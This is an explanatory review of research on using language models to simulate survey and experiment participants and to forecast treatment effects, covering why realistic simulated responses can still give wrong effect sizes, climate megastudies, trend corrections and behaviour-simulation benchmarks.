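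Chen and colleagues had a model predict conclusions directly, without simulating participants. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus first extracted each experiment's design and conclusions from the paper. The team checked the extractions by hand and threw out 377 conclusions that were incomprehensible or did not appear in the paper, leaving 1,261. They also removed exact numbers from the conclusions, so the test covers the direction of effects but not their size. An OpenAI model then read each design and chose among the true conclusion, its reverse and no relationship, as in the team's earlier test on 15 experiments.

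Each model answered every question 20 times, and its score on a conclusion is the share of correct answers. GPT-4o averaged 75 percent with a simple prompt and 78 percent when it first listed the factors that should decide the answer. GPT-3.5 averaged 61 and 68 percent.

Random guessing would score 33 percent, but that baseline is too easy because published papers tend to report that a treatment had an effect. A forecaster who never chose "no relationship" and guessed randomly between the other two answers would be right nearly half the time. The description of the design also came from the finished paper, whose authors already knew their results. The manual check found no conclusions in these descriptions, but subtler hints in the wording could have remained.

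The model was right 78 percent of the time on average. It was right nearly every time on 71 percent of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18 percent, so asking it again helps little. If it repeats the same wrong answer on each conclusion it usually gets wrong, an answer it gives every time is right in about 80 percent of cases (71 out of 89), hardly more than the average.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but their evidence is thin. No topic had a significant effect on accuracy by itself, though some did in combination with the tone of the conclusion. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, did better on positive conclusions about ethnicity. For the most accurate version of the method, however, topic and tone together explained less than 2 percent of the variation in accuracy, no more than chance could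 produce. A user can't reliably tell from the topic whether a prediction belongs to the 71 percent or the 18 percent.

The study's test also doesn't rule out memorisation. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and the model was more accurate on papers published in 2024 than on those from any other year. But economists usually circulate a working paper for years before a leading journal publishes it, so the model could have read many of the 2024 results in working papers.

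### Forecasts by current models

Vivalt avoids both problems by starting from the plans researchers register before a trial and dating each result by when it first became public. She asked recent models to forecast the size of each effect from the plan alone, without web access. The main sample contains 1,459 questions from 36 economics papers whose results first became public in 2026.

She measures effects in standard deviations of the outcome. For GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, she used only results released since May 2026, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. The median error was 0.053 standard deviations and the mean error 0.098. If 70 percent of patients attend without a reminder, those errors correspond to about 2.4 and 4.5 percentage points of attendance.

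The table compares forecasters on these 21 papers. Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 are Anthropic models.

| Forecast | Training or knowledge cutoff | Mean squared error | Relative to predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | – | 0.040 | 100% |
| Average effect in the other papers | – | 0.035 | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 | 75% |
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 | 57% |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 | 59% |
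| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 | 53% |

Part of the remaining error is sampling noise in the trials. Where Vivalt could subtract this noise, GPT-6 Astra's error was 38 percent of the error from always predicting zero effect.

The training cutoffs suggest that leaked results don't explain the models' accuracy. Opus 4.6 did almost as well as GPT-6 Astra, even though Opus 4.6's training data ended at least eight months before any of these results came out. If leaks explained the accuracy, we would expect models with later cutoffs to have a clearer advantage. Vivalt also removed each model's most accurately forecast papers one at a time, up to about half of the sample, and the models still forecast the remaining papers more accurately than the average effect did.

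These forecasts exaggerated effects much less than GPT-4's simulations did. When GPT-6 Astra's forecast was higher by 0.10 standard deviations, the measured effect was higher by 0.086 on average. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Each model gave a range that should contain the result 80 percent of the time, and for all but GPT-5.1 it did so 75 to 83 percent of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so the width of the range gives users some warning of which forecasts are likely to be less accurate.

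The sample is probably easier to forecast than average. Models derived 14,103 questions from 39 registered plans, and most dropped out, usually because the paper reported no result that clearly matched. Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be better when the plans were longer. She also had no human forecasts of the same effects, so we can't tell from this study whether the models beat experts.

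Current models do worse when they simulate each participant's responses. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) introduces a specialised model called Chiron and compares it with four general models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 15 studies with 45 experimental conditions. Each model generated responses for 4,277 simulated participants.

| | General models | Chiron |
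|---|---|---|
| Correlation of simulated and human effects | 0.54 to 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Average error, in standard deviations | 0.80 to 3.90 | 0.22 |
| Real effects correctly detected | 29 to 31 | 20 |
| Null effects correctly recognised | 2 to 5 | 14 |

An average error of 0.8 standard deviations is as big as an effect that social scientists conventionally call large. Much of the error may come from measuring effects in standard deviations, because simulated answers vary too little. For example, if a treatment moves real answers by 0.5 points and their standard deviation is 1.5, the effect is 0.33. If the simulated answers move by twice as much and their standard deviation is only 0.3, the simulated effect is 3.3. In one comparison, three of the general models produced no variation within the conditions, so their effects in standard deviations were undefined.

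The results for null effects are more worrying. The tests included at least 14 treatments that made no detectable difference to people. Chiron correctly predicted no effect for 14 of them, while the general models wrongly predicted an effect for at least nine. Chiron predicts effects less readily, and it missed about ten real effects that the general models detected. The comparison is small and comes from the paper that introduces Chiron.

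Vivalt's forecasts and these simulations concern different experiments, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the method. But the general models in both studies come from similar generations, and the contrast suggests that a current model asked for an effect size can moderate its answer in a way that a group of simulated participants can't.

### Choosing a message, forecasting a benefit and planning a trial

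A clinic that wants the best of 20 reminders needs a good ranking, and even a weak correlation between simulated and measured effects helps. In the invented megastudy above, that correlation is only 0.37. If effects and errors follow bell curves, choosing the reminder with the largest simulated effect would raise attendance by 1.3 points more, on average, than choosing one at random. If the clinic knew every reminder's true effect, the average gain would be 2.8 points. The clinic could improve on simulation alone by testing the top few reminders on patients. Hewitt recommends a similar use, and told Miller that trust in the model matters less when it only helps to select conditions or wording.

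Someone who wants to do harm could also use a model to rank messages. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media content most likely to reduce people's willingness to get a COVID vaccine. As Bickley notes, a model that refuses to write such content might still help someone choose it.

Forecasting the benefit requires an accurate effect size, but the reminder with the largest simulated effect is likely to be one that the simulation overestimates. In the same example, the winning reminder's simulated effect would be about 6.3 points above the average reminder's, while its true advantage is 1.3 points. This error arises even though the simulation doesn't exaggerate effects in general, and a model that doubles effects would increase it. Shrinking the estimates by a factor learned from human experiments can help, but the clinic needs those experiments first.

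If simulated effects usually have the same sign as measured ones, the clinic can use a simulation to predict whether a reminder is likely to help or backfire. How useful this is depends on how often treatments backfire. If 18 of the 20 reminders raise attendance, a forecaster who always predicts an increase gets 90 percent of the signs right but never identifies the harmful ones. Vivalt found few negative effects among her results, so the same strategy would score well there too. A correct sign also doesn't show that an effect is large enough to be worth paying for, and the general models' record on null effects suggests that simulated participants are a poor way to find out whether a treatment works. Users can't judge accuracy by how realistic the answers look, either. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* found, in a large climate study, that models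 with similar realism differed widely in how accurately they estimated treatment effects.

Exaggerated effects do the most damage when a simulation is used to set a trial's sample size, because the number of participants needed grows with the inverse square of the effect. Suppose 70 percent of patients attend without a reminder, a text reminder adds 5 points, and a simulation predicts 10. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point effect, the clinic would recruit about 290 patients per arm. The same chance of detecting a 5-point effect requires about 1,250 per arm. With only 290, the trial has a 27 percent chance of detecting the effect, and the clinic would probably conclude that a useful reminder doesn't work. It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest effect that would justify the cost of the texts, which the clinic can calculate without a forecast.

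## Why realistic responses can give wrong effects

A clinic that has never run a trial can't compare a simulated effect with a measured one, so it will probably use its attendance records to check whether simulated patients turn up about as often as real ones. Researchers often do something similar, because surveys and control groups supply plenty of real answers. Testing a simulated effect requires a randomised experiment on the same treatment, and anyone who already has one needs the simulation less.

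The usual check measures statistical realism, which is how closely simulated responses resemble real ones within a condition. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026), for example, compares data from 15 models with seven social surveys on five types of statistical pattern. A survey without treatment arms can't measure treatment-effect accuracy, which is how closely the simulated difference between arms matches the difference in a real experiment.

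### How a good fit hides a bad effect

Suppose people rate their support for a climate policy from 0 to 100. The average is 70 in the control arm and 72 among people who read a message, so the message's effect is 2 points. Individual ratings follow a bell curve around these averages, with a standard deviation of 20. In the simulations below, all simulated participants in the same arm give the same rating, which is the simulated average for that arm. The last column shows the average distance between a simulated rating and a real person's rating.

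| | Control | Treatment | Effect | Average miss per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70 | 72 | 2 | – |
| Simulation A | 62 | 64 | 2 | 17.2 |
| Simulation B | 69 | 75 | 6 | 16.1 |
| Simulation C | 70 | 72 | 2 | 16.0 |

A simulation can match the real outcome levels more closely than another and still estimate the treatment effect less accurately. In the clinic example, simulation B is closer than A to the real level in both arms, but its estimate of the effect is three times the true one.

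The last column doesn't reveal the problem either. B scores 16.1, and C, which has both averages exactly right, scores 16.0. Nearly all of the error in these scores comes from differences between people, which are so much larger than the effect of a message that an error bigger than the whole effect barely changes the score. Checking the control arm alone is an even weaker test, because B is only 1 point off there.

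*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* argues that matching observed outcomes is not the same as identifying the process that produces them.

### Eleven climate interventions in 62 countries

In *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, Li and Ji (2026) measured both kinds of accuracy on the same simulations. Their human data come from a megastudy by Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. The study randomly assigned participants to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. Some interventions presented facts, such as the share of climate scientists who agree that human activity is warming the Earth. In others, participants completed a task, such as writing a letter to a child who would read it in 25 years.

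Li and Ji used three outcomes: belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and a real behaviour. The behaviour was completing up to eight pages of a tedious number-screening task, with each page funding the planting of a tree. The real effects were small. On a 100-point scale, the largest increase from any intervention was 2.3 points for belief and 2.6 for policy support. No intervention increased tree planting, and Vlasceanu and colleagues found that four appeared to reduce it.

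Li and Ji then simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each persona included a real participant's age, gender, country, education, household possessions, social status, political views and guess at how many climate scientists agree. If the participant was in a treatment group, the prompt also included the intervention text. The table compares the models with a linear regression. All errors are in points on a 100-point scale, and effect errors are the average distance between simulated and measured effects within each country.

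| | Regression | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response error: belief | 15.3 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 18.0 |
| Response error: policy support | 13.9 | 16.1 | 15.2 | 17.2 |
| Response error: tree planting | 39.7 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 43.2 |
| **Response error: average** | 23.0 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 26.1 |
| Effect error: belief | 3.0 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Effect error: policy support | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
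| Effect error: tree planting | 7.2 | 14.5 | 16.4 | 8.4 |
| **Effect error: average** | 4.4 | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.1 |

The models' response errors were only 6 to 14 percent larger than the regression's, but their effect errors were about twice as large.

The comparison is uneven, because the regression was fitted to the real outcomes of other participants in the same experiment and the language models were given none. Li and Ji also describe the fitting in two ways. In their methods section, they fit a separate regression to each arm, so the regressions could recover the effect from treated people's answers. A note to their results instead describes demographic models fitted to all 12 arms together. Unless such a model includes the arm as a predictor, it has no information about who was treated and predicts almost no effect for anyone. Its error of 4.4 points would then be roughly the error from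 always predicting zero effect, which would be smaller than the language models' error.

Noise in the human results accounts for some of the error in every effect. An average country has about 80 participants per arm. If belief scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points, chance alone shifts a measured effect by 2.5 points on average. That could account for most of the regression's 3.0-point error on belief, but not for errors of 6.5 to 12.5 points.

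### Choosing a prompt by its realism

Li and Ji next tried to improve the simulations, much as a careful researcher without a trial would.

1. They took 5,093 people from the control group and measured how far the simulated answers were from the real ones.
2. They tried five changes to the basic prompt. Three added outside information: the real answers of six similar people, facts about the country, or national statistics on the outcome. The other two made the model reason first, either freely or according to a theory of environmental behaviour.
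3. They kept the best prompt of each kind. The six examples cut the average response error from 23.8 to 22.9 points. The theory-based prompt left it at 23.8.
4. They ran both prompts on the full sample and compared the simulated effects with the measured ones, for three models and three outcomes.

The prompt with examples fit the responses best, but it increased the effect error in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, the error rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points with Gemini and from 8.4 to 44.2 with Claude. The theory-based prompt reduced the effect error in eight of the nine combinations and cut each model's average effect error by 34 to 41 percent. With Claude, the error fell from 12.5 to 3.9 points for belief and from 6.5 to 3.5 for policy support, but rose from 8.4 to 8.7 for tree planting.

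The first three steps couldn't have revealed any of this, because nobody in the control group received a treatment. Even on the full sample, the choice of prompt explained less than 1 percent of the variation in response error, so response error is a poor basis for choosing a prompt. By itself and in combination with the type of outcome, the choice of prompt explained 24 to 65 percent of the variation in effect error.

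It is odd that the examples failed, because the six shown for someone in a treatment arm came from real people in that arm and so contained information about the effect. Real tree planting differed little between arms, so the examples should have differed little too. The 44-point error suggests that Claude used similar examples very differently when they appeared with a treatment text, although a fault in the procedure could also explain it.

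The other prompt may have succeeded simply because it shrinks simulated effects. It follows value-belief-norm theory, in which people's values shape their beliefs about the environment, and those beliefs create a sense of obligation that leads to action. The model first infers the persona's values, beliefs and sense of obligation, and then answers with those notes in its context. The notes probably anchor the answers in both arms, which would make the difference between them smaller. That reduces the error when the real effects are close to zero, but might increase it in an experiment with large effects.

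Li and Ji repeated the analysis on two other climate experiments. One, by Spampatti and colleagues, tested six ways of protecting people against disinformation in 12 countries. The other, by Većkalov and colleagues, tested two messages about the scientific consensus in 27 countries.

| Experiment | Prompt | Response error | Effect error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Basic | 28.1 | 26.5 |
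| Disinformation | Six examples | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| Disinformation | Theory-based | 29.7 | 4.3 |
| Consensus | Basic | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| Consensus | Six examples | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| Consensus | Theory-based | 11.5 | 2.9 |

In both experiments, the theory-based prompt gave the least realistic responses and the most accurate effects. In the disinformation experiment, the prompt with examples gave more realistic responses and more accurate effects than the basic prompt, so choosing by realism would have improved the effects, but less than choosing the theory-based prompt. In the consensus experiment, the three prompts barely differed, and the models did about as well as the regressions on both realism and effect accuracy.

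### Behaviour that follows attitudes too closely

Li and Ji propose two causes for the errors. One is that simulated people act on their attitudes more consistently than real people do. Among the real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and tree planting was 0.11. Among GPT's simulated participants, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with the examples and 0.75 with the theory-based prompt. The model answered about belief and planting in separate runs, so it wasn't matching an earlier answer.

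The simulated effects on belief and on planting were also too closely correlated. The correlation was 0.82 with the theory-based prompt, but −0.03 in the human data. Sampling noise pulls the human figure towards zero, though hardly enough to explain such a large gap. Li and Ji suspect the high correlation comes from the training text, where people usually give reasons for what they do and less is written about those who worry about the climate but do nothing about it.

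The pattern appears in other subjects. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) gave models the profiles of respondents to three surveys on misinformation, two American and one South Korean. Among the real respondents, the correlation between believing false claims and being willing to share them ranged from 0.34 to 0.61, and the models systematically overstated it. They also relied too much on the attitudes in the profile and gave little weight to the person's social network. Willingness to share is a stated intention, so this test doesn't measure actual behaviour. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), simulations scored 65.9 out of 100 for matching known findings about attitudes and 56.1 for findings about behaviour.

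This explanation doesn't fit the results of the theory-based prompt, which produced the tightest link between attitudes and behaviour but also the smallest effect errors. The link therefore can't be the main source of error overall. It may still contribute to errors in the effects on behaviour, because the prompt mostly reduced errors for belief and policy support.

Instructions meant to loosen the link between attitudes and behaviour did little. Telling GPT to infer the two separately didn't consistently improve the simulated effects on planting. Telling it that behaviour usually changes less and more slowly than attitudes reduced the error from 1.36 to 1.20 points for the scientific-consensus message, but raised it from 0.24 to 0.88 for an exercise in imagining one's future self. These errors, which are for each intervention as a whole, are much smaller than GPT's error of 14.5 points within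 countries, presumably because errors in different countries partly cancel, so the instruction had little left to correct.

Time may also explain the errors on tree planting. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that the interventions that seemed to reduce planting also took the longest. Participants may have had limited time for the survey, and so less left for planting after a long intervention. After adjusting for time, they found that five other interventions increased planting. A simulated participant loses no time when told to write a letter, so a model could miss this effect even if it perfectly understood the gap between attitudes and behaviour.

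### Treatments that text conveys poorly

The second proposed cause is that text conveys some treatments better than others. A model can read the same argument a person reads, but an imagination exercise works through the experience it evokes, which varies between people and mostly goes unrecorded. Li and Ji sorted the 11 interventions into three types and calculated how much GPT overestimated their effects with the basic prompt.

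| Type of intervention | Belief | Policy support |
|---|---|---|
| Imagination and emotion, such as a letter to the future | +10.1 points | +6.2 points |
| Facts and arguments, such as the scientific consensus | +8.1 points | +5.5 points |
| Social norms and group values | +3.3 points | +3.8 points |

The explanation fits the ordering, but it doesn't easily account for the direction of the errors. If the text failed to convey the experience, we might expect GPT to underestimate the effect, but it overestimated it. GPT may predict that an exercise will work as its designers intended. Its predictions may also have been partly right, since the first type includes the interventions with the largest real effects on both belief and policy support. A model could correctly rank these treatments as the strongest and still predict effects several times too large.

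Li and Ji tested whether GPT was responding to the content of the interventions by having another model rewrite three of them, each in three ways. One version only paraphrased the text, one removed its persuasive force, and one reversed its message. For example, the original consensus message attributes climate change mainly to human activity. The weakened version describes the causes as still under study, and the reversed version attributes climate change to natural cycles.

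Weakening the consensus message reduced GPT's overestimate by 4.5 points for belief and 3.7 for policy support. For a message about changing social norms, the reductions were 2.3 and 1.8 points, and for the future-self exercise only 1.2 and 0.3. So the arguments do affect GPT's responses, but the wording of the exercise matters much less. The simulated effects on tree planting did not change coherently with the edits.

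This test measures how sensitive the simulation is to the edits but can't establish its accuracy, because no people read the edited texts. Li and Ji compared the simulated effect of the weakened message with the human effect of the original. The error shrank because weakening the message reduced the simulated effect, which happened to bring it closer to that human effect.

### Realism and effects across countries

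Including a person's country in the prompt can make simulated differences between countries much more realistic. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites work by C. Wang on the European Social Survey in which adding the country raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. In the climate megastudy, the six examples raised a similar correlation from about 0.39 to 0.65.

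The next table gives the reduction in error from the better prompts in members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, minus the reduction elsewhere. Positive numbers mean that error fell more in OECD countries, and asterisks mark differences that were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response error, six examples | +0.6* | −0.1 | +0.5 |
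| Response error, theory-based | +1.6* | +1.5* | +2.3* |
| Effect error, six examples | +0.5 | +3.2* | +0.9 |
| Effect error, theory-based | −0.8 | +1.4* | −1.3* |

The theory-based prompt improved realism more in richer countries than in the others for all three models. GPT's estimates of treatment effects showed no matching gain in accuracy, and Claude's improved more in the other countries. Only Gemini's errors in estimated effects also changed in favour of richer countries.

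A country's response error was a poor predictor of its effect error. With GPT, the correlation between the two was 0.22 for belief, 0.12 for policy support and −0.08 for tree planting. Two countries were among both the ten with the smallest response errors and the ten with the smallest effect errors, about as many as would be expected by chance. Noise must explain part of this, because a country's rank by effect error depends partly on its sample size. Venezuela had 110 participants, or about nine per arm, so chance could shift a measured effect there by around 7 points on average.

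Realism was a better guide to effect errors when comparing political groups. All three models had larger response errors for right-leaning people than for left-leaning people, and their effect errors differed in the same direction. The gap in effect error was clear only with Claude, where it reached 9.4 points.

### Stronger models and other subjects

Li and Ji used small models that are now old, and tested only one topic, climate change, on which real effects are tiny. Average belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100, so it had little room to rise. Their results don't contradict the strong correlations that Ashokkumar and colleagues found with GPT-4 across 70 survey experiments, since the effects GPT-4 simulated were also too large.

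Matching simulated people to real ones in detail hasn't solved the problem elsewhere. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini simulated 176 Republicans, each matched to a real participant on demographics, trust in the media and familiarity with every headline. The model still overestimated how much more receptive they would be to news after an AI debiased it. The problem also varies by model. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared how real and simulated people revise their views after reading messages from others, and found significant differences for only some models.

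Newer models don't necessarily do better. In the tests of the specialised model Chiron, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had larger errors in their estimated effects than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open model, and matched the distribution of human answers less closely. Chiron, described in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, is the same Qwen model trained on data that included 63 other experiments. This training improved both its responses and its effects.

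Realism and effect accuracy rose and fell together in that study, unlike with the climate prompts. But much of the connection comes from the arithmetic of measuring effects in standard deviations, which inflates them when answers vary too little. The training data also matched the real effects of the 63 experiments, so Chiron learned both realism and effect accuracy directly.

A language model can also forecast a treatment's effect directly, without simulating responses, and current models look better at this. Vivalt finds that they seem to predict effects in economics more accurately than averages of earlier studies of similar programmes do, although the two sets of studies differ.

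Even accurate forecasts of effects may depend little on what the model is told about the treatment. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, had models predict the difference between arms in clinical trials, then repeated the test with the treatment hidden. For 878 comparisons with yes-or-no outcomes, the table shows the fraction by which each model reduced squared error compared with always predicting the average effect.

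| Model | Treatment hidden | Treatment shown |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model trained on past trials | 30% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% |

The models kept most of their accuracy when the treatment was hidden, and the statistical model did better without it. Claude Sonnet 5 improved the most when the treatment was shown, and its prediction changed sign in 86 percent of cases when Koyun swapped the arms, so it was responding to the treatment. Even with the treatment hidden, a language model could name the class of drug from the rest of the description 45 percent of the time, so the test understates how much knowledge of treatments contributes to the models' accuracy.

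These are drug trials, but a clinic could run the same check on its simulated patients by replacing the reminder with "the patient receives a message" and seeing how much the estimated effect changes. If it barely changes, the estimate reflects the model's predictions about messages in general, and the clinic shouldn't use it to choose the wording.

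## Simulated and observed trends over time

A clinic that pays for reminders every month also wants to know whether they keep working. It can record attendance with reminders, but it has to estimate what attendance would have been without them in the same months. If it uses a simulation for this, the simulation has to get the trend right as well as the level in any one month. The trend error is the simulated change minus the real change, which equals the change in level bias (the simulated level minus the real one). A simulation that is always 8 points too high therefore has no trend error.

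### Why a trajectory is harder than a single answer

People's behavior depends on what they did before, so errors in one simulated step carry over into the next. Suppose patients who came to their last appointment come to the next one 90 percent of the time, and patients who missed it come 10 percent of the time. If attendance starts at 50 percent, it stays there. A model that overestimates both rates by 2 percentage points predicts 52 percent attendance at the first simulated appointment, 56.7 percent at the fifth and eventually 60 percent. Small errors grow more when behavior depends more strongly on past behavior.

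The researcher also has to decide how the simulated person remembers the past. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had groups of six simulated Koreans debate policy questions for three rounds. About half the participants changed sides when the prompt didn't mention their starting position. Adding one line that restated it greatly reduced these changes in all six models tested.

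Dropout can create a trend even if nobody's behavior changes. Suppose half of a clinic's patients attend 90 percent of their appointments and the other half attend 30 percent, so that overall attendance is 60 percent. If half of the unreliable patients leave the clinic, attendance among those who remain is 70 percent. A reminder that persuaded these patients to stay would therefore seem to lower attendance by 10 points compared with no reminder. A simulation in which no patients leave would not reproduce this effect.

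Outside events also change behaviour, and a simulation includes them only if the researcher supplies them or they are in the model's training data. *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 514 survey respondents' support for phasing out combustion-engine cars over 16 quarters, from early 2025 to the end of 2028, with and without added policy events. Nobody can check the results for the second half of that period yet.

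Simulated people may also change their answers for no reason. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares repeated answers from simulated people with those of real respondents who took the same survey twice, ten days apart. The real respondents switched sides on 8.1 percent of questions. With a Qwen model, the standard types of persona switched on 14.9 to 18.1 percent, and personas built with the paper's method switched on 7.4 percent. Random switches in opposite directions largely cancel in an average, so they distort individual trajectories more than the overall trend.

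### Correcting a trend with an earlier period

Real data from before the treatment can be used to remove a constant bias from a simulation. Suppose 40 percent of a clinic's patients attended in spring, before it sent any reminders, and the simulation gives 48 percent for the same period. In autumn the clinic sends reminders and 60 percent attend, while the simulation without reminders gives 58 percent. Comparing the two autumn figures directly gives an effect of only 2 points, because all of the bias in the simulated control arm goes into the estimate. Subtracting the 8-point error seen in spring lowers the simulated autumn figure to 50 percent and raises the estimated effect to 10 points.

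The same calculation compares the real change with the simulated one:

(60 − 40) − (58 − 48) = 10 points

This has the form of a difference-in-differences estimate, a standard method for studying policies without a randomised trial. The method normally compares a treated group with an untreated one. It relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that both groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had received the treatment. Here the simulation takes the place of the untreated group, so the clinic has to assume that simulated attendance changes by as much as real attendance would have changed without reminders. In terms of level bias,

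estimate = true effect − (later bias − earlier bias)

If the bias has grown from 8 to 12 points by autumn, real attendance without reminders would have been 46 percent. The true effect would then be 14 points, and the estimate of 10 would be 4 points too low.

The clinic can't measure the bias in autumn, because all its patients got reminders then, but it can measure the bias in several earlier periods. A steady bias of 8 points over the last four quarters would be reassuring, but a rise from 2 to 4, 6 and 8 would suggest that subtracting 8 is no longer enough. Even if the bias was steady before, it could have changed in autumn.

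The estimated effect also depends on whether the clinic treats the bias as a difference or a ratio. In spring the simulated rate was 8 points higher than the observed rate, or 1.2 times as high. Dividing 58 percent by 1.2, rather than subtracting 8 points, gives 48.3 percent and an effect of 11.7 points. Both corrections fit the spring data perfectly.

Timing causes another problem, because people often intervene when things are at their worst. *Counterfactual Public Opinion Projection for Intervention Decision-Making* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of official announcements, which often come when public attention to an event is near its peak. Attention would have fallen anyway, but the fall is attributed to the announcement. Similarly, suppose the clinic's spring attendance was 6 points below normal because of a flu outbreak that the simulation didn't include. Then only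 2 points of the simulation's 8-point error are lasting bias. Subtracting all 8 in autumn puts attendance without reminders at 50 percent instead of 56, and overstates the effect of reminders by 6 points.

The correction can make an estimate much worse, as it would have in the elections that Argyle and colleagues simulated. The simulated Republican share for 2020 was 6.0 points too high, and using the 2016 error to correct it would have added another 4.5 points, raising the error to 10.5. The personas also changed between the two elections. A researcher who relies on an earlier period should at least keep the model and the prompt the same.

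### Six simulated panels and a real one

Jang and colleagues simulated participants in a deliberative poll that South Korea held in 2017 on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Organisers surveyed the real participants before and after they received information from both sides and took part in a three-day session. The researchers built 498 simulated participants using age, sex, province, occupation and party from the first survey. The simulated participants read short summaries of the arguments and debated in groups of six.

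Among real participants who chose a side, 57.0 percent wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3 percent after receiving information and 59.2 percent at the end. In the six models' simulations, initial support ranged from 29 to 89 percent. Reading the summaries lowered support in five of them, and all six ended with a majority against resuming.

The last column below applies the correction from an earlier period to these figures by subtracting each model's error in the first survey from its final figure.

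| | First survey | After deliberation | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 45.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 43.0% | 11.0% |

Both models started too high and ended too low, so the correction made them much worse. The correction helped the other four and brought one of them to 58.9 percent, which is almost exactly right. Across all six, the average error fell only from 17.7 to 16.8 points. This test is harsh because the models had to predict the response to the information and the debate as well as any background trend. The clinic would only need the bias to be constant among patients who receive nothing.

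The debate itself explains little of the simulated change. When the simulated participants saw only their own earlier statements, their final support was within 9 points of its level after the debate. Jang and colleagues also gave them the same counterargument while varying its stated source. Between 81 and 93 percent switched sides when the prompt presented it as their own previous statement, and in every model fewer switched when it was attributed to another participant than when no source was given. The real session included expert presentations, questions and moderators, so a simulation based on short summaries may have had little chance of reproducing it.

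### Three months on a video app

Apps log nearly everything their users do in them, which gives a more continuous record than surveys taken at a few points in time. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniBehavior, a benchmark built from the logs of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. It follows 200 users from September to November 2025 and contains 2.12 million interactions of 22 kinds, such as liking a video, sending a gift during a live stream, buying a product and complaining to customer service. The researchers grouped users by behaviour and chose one from each group, so the sample is varied but doesn't reflect how common each kind of user is on the platform.

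A short history is not enough. The researchers used a language model to trace the events behind 180 purchases and similar decisions in the logs, and checked its results by hand. More than 60 percent of the decisions depended on something that happened more than three days earlier.

Eleven models then predicted what a user did next in 6,000 cases, given the user's profile, history and current situation. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100, while three people averaged 56.11 on a sample of the same tasks. Extending the history from 32,000 tokens (pieces of text) to as many as 128,000 did not consistently improve the scores. All the models are now about a year old or older.

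The history did contain useful information. One measure is how often a model rates an action the user took as more likely than one the user didn't take; random guessing would score 0.5. Qwen3-235B scored 0.67 with the user's own history, 0.52 with no history and 0.49 with another user's history.

The errors had a consistent pattern:

- **Too active.** Real users took the actions in question less than 10 percent of the time. Models such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimated engagement by 40 to 60 percent.
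- **Too positive.** Real customers often expressed strong anger to customer service. Simulated customers were mostly neutral or positive, and more polite.
- **Too alike.** The researchers compared how much each user's behaviour varied over time with how much it differed from other users' behaviour. The ratio was about 0.29 for real users and 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated ones, so a simulated user was nearly as different from themselves as from anyone else.

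Excess activity would matter less for estimating an intervention's effect if it were equal in both arms. But simulated users who hardly ever ignore anything are poorly suited to testing a feature meant to keep bored users from leaving. OmniBehavior doesn't test an intervention. Its task is also easier than simulating a trajectory, because the models predict each action from the user's real history, so their mistakes don't affect later steps.

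### What larger models would add

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, examined whether such problems will go away as models grow. They evaluated 85 models that shared the Qwen3 architecture and the same web training text. The models had 0.2 to 12 billion parameters, and their training compute varied by a factor of 100.

One of the three tasks, longitudinal forecasting, used Americans' Changing Lives, a study that surveyed the same people six times between 1986 and 2019. The models used a person's answers from earlier waves to predict an answer in the 2019 wave. More computing power steadily reduced the prediction error, and differences in computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in error.

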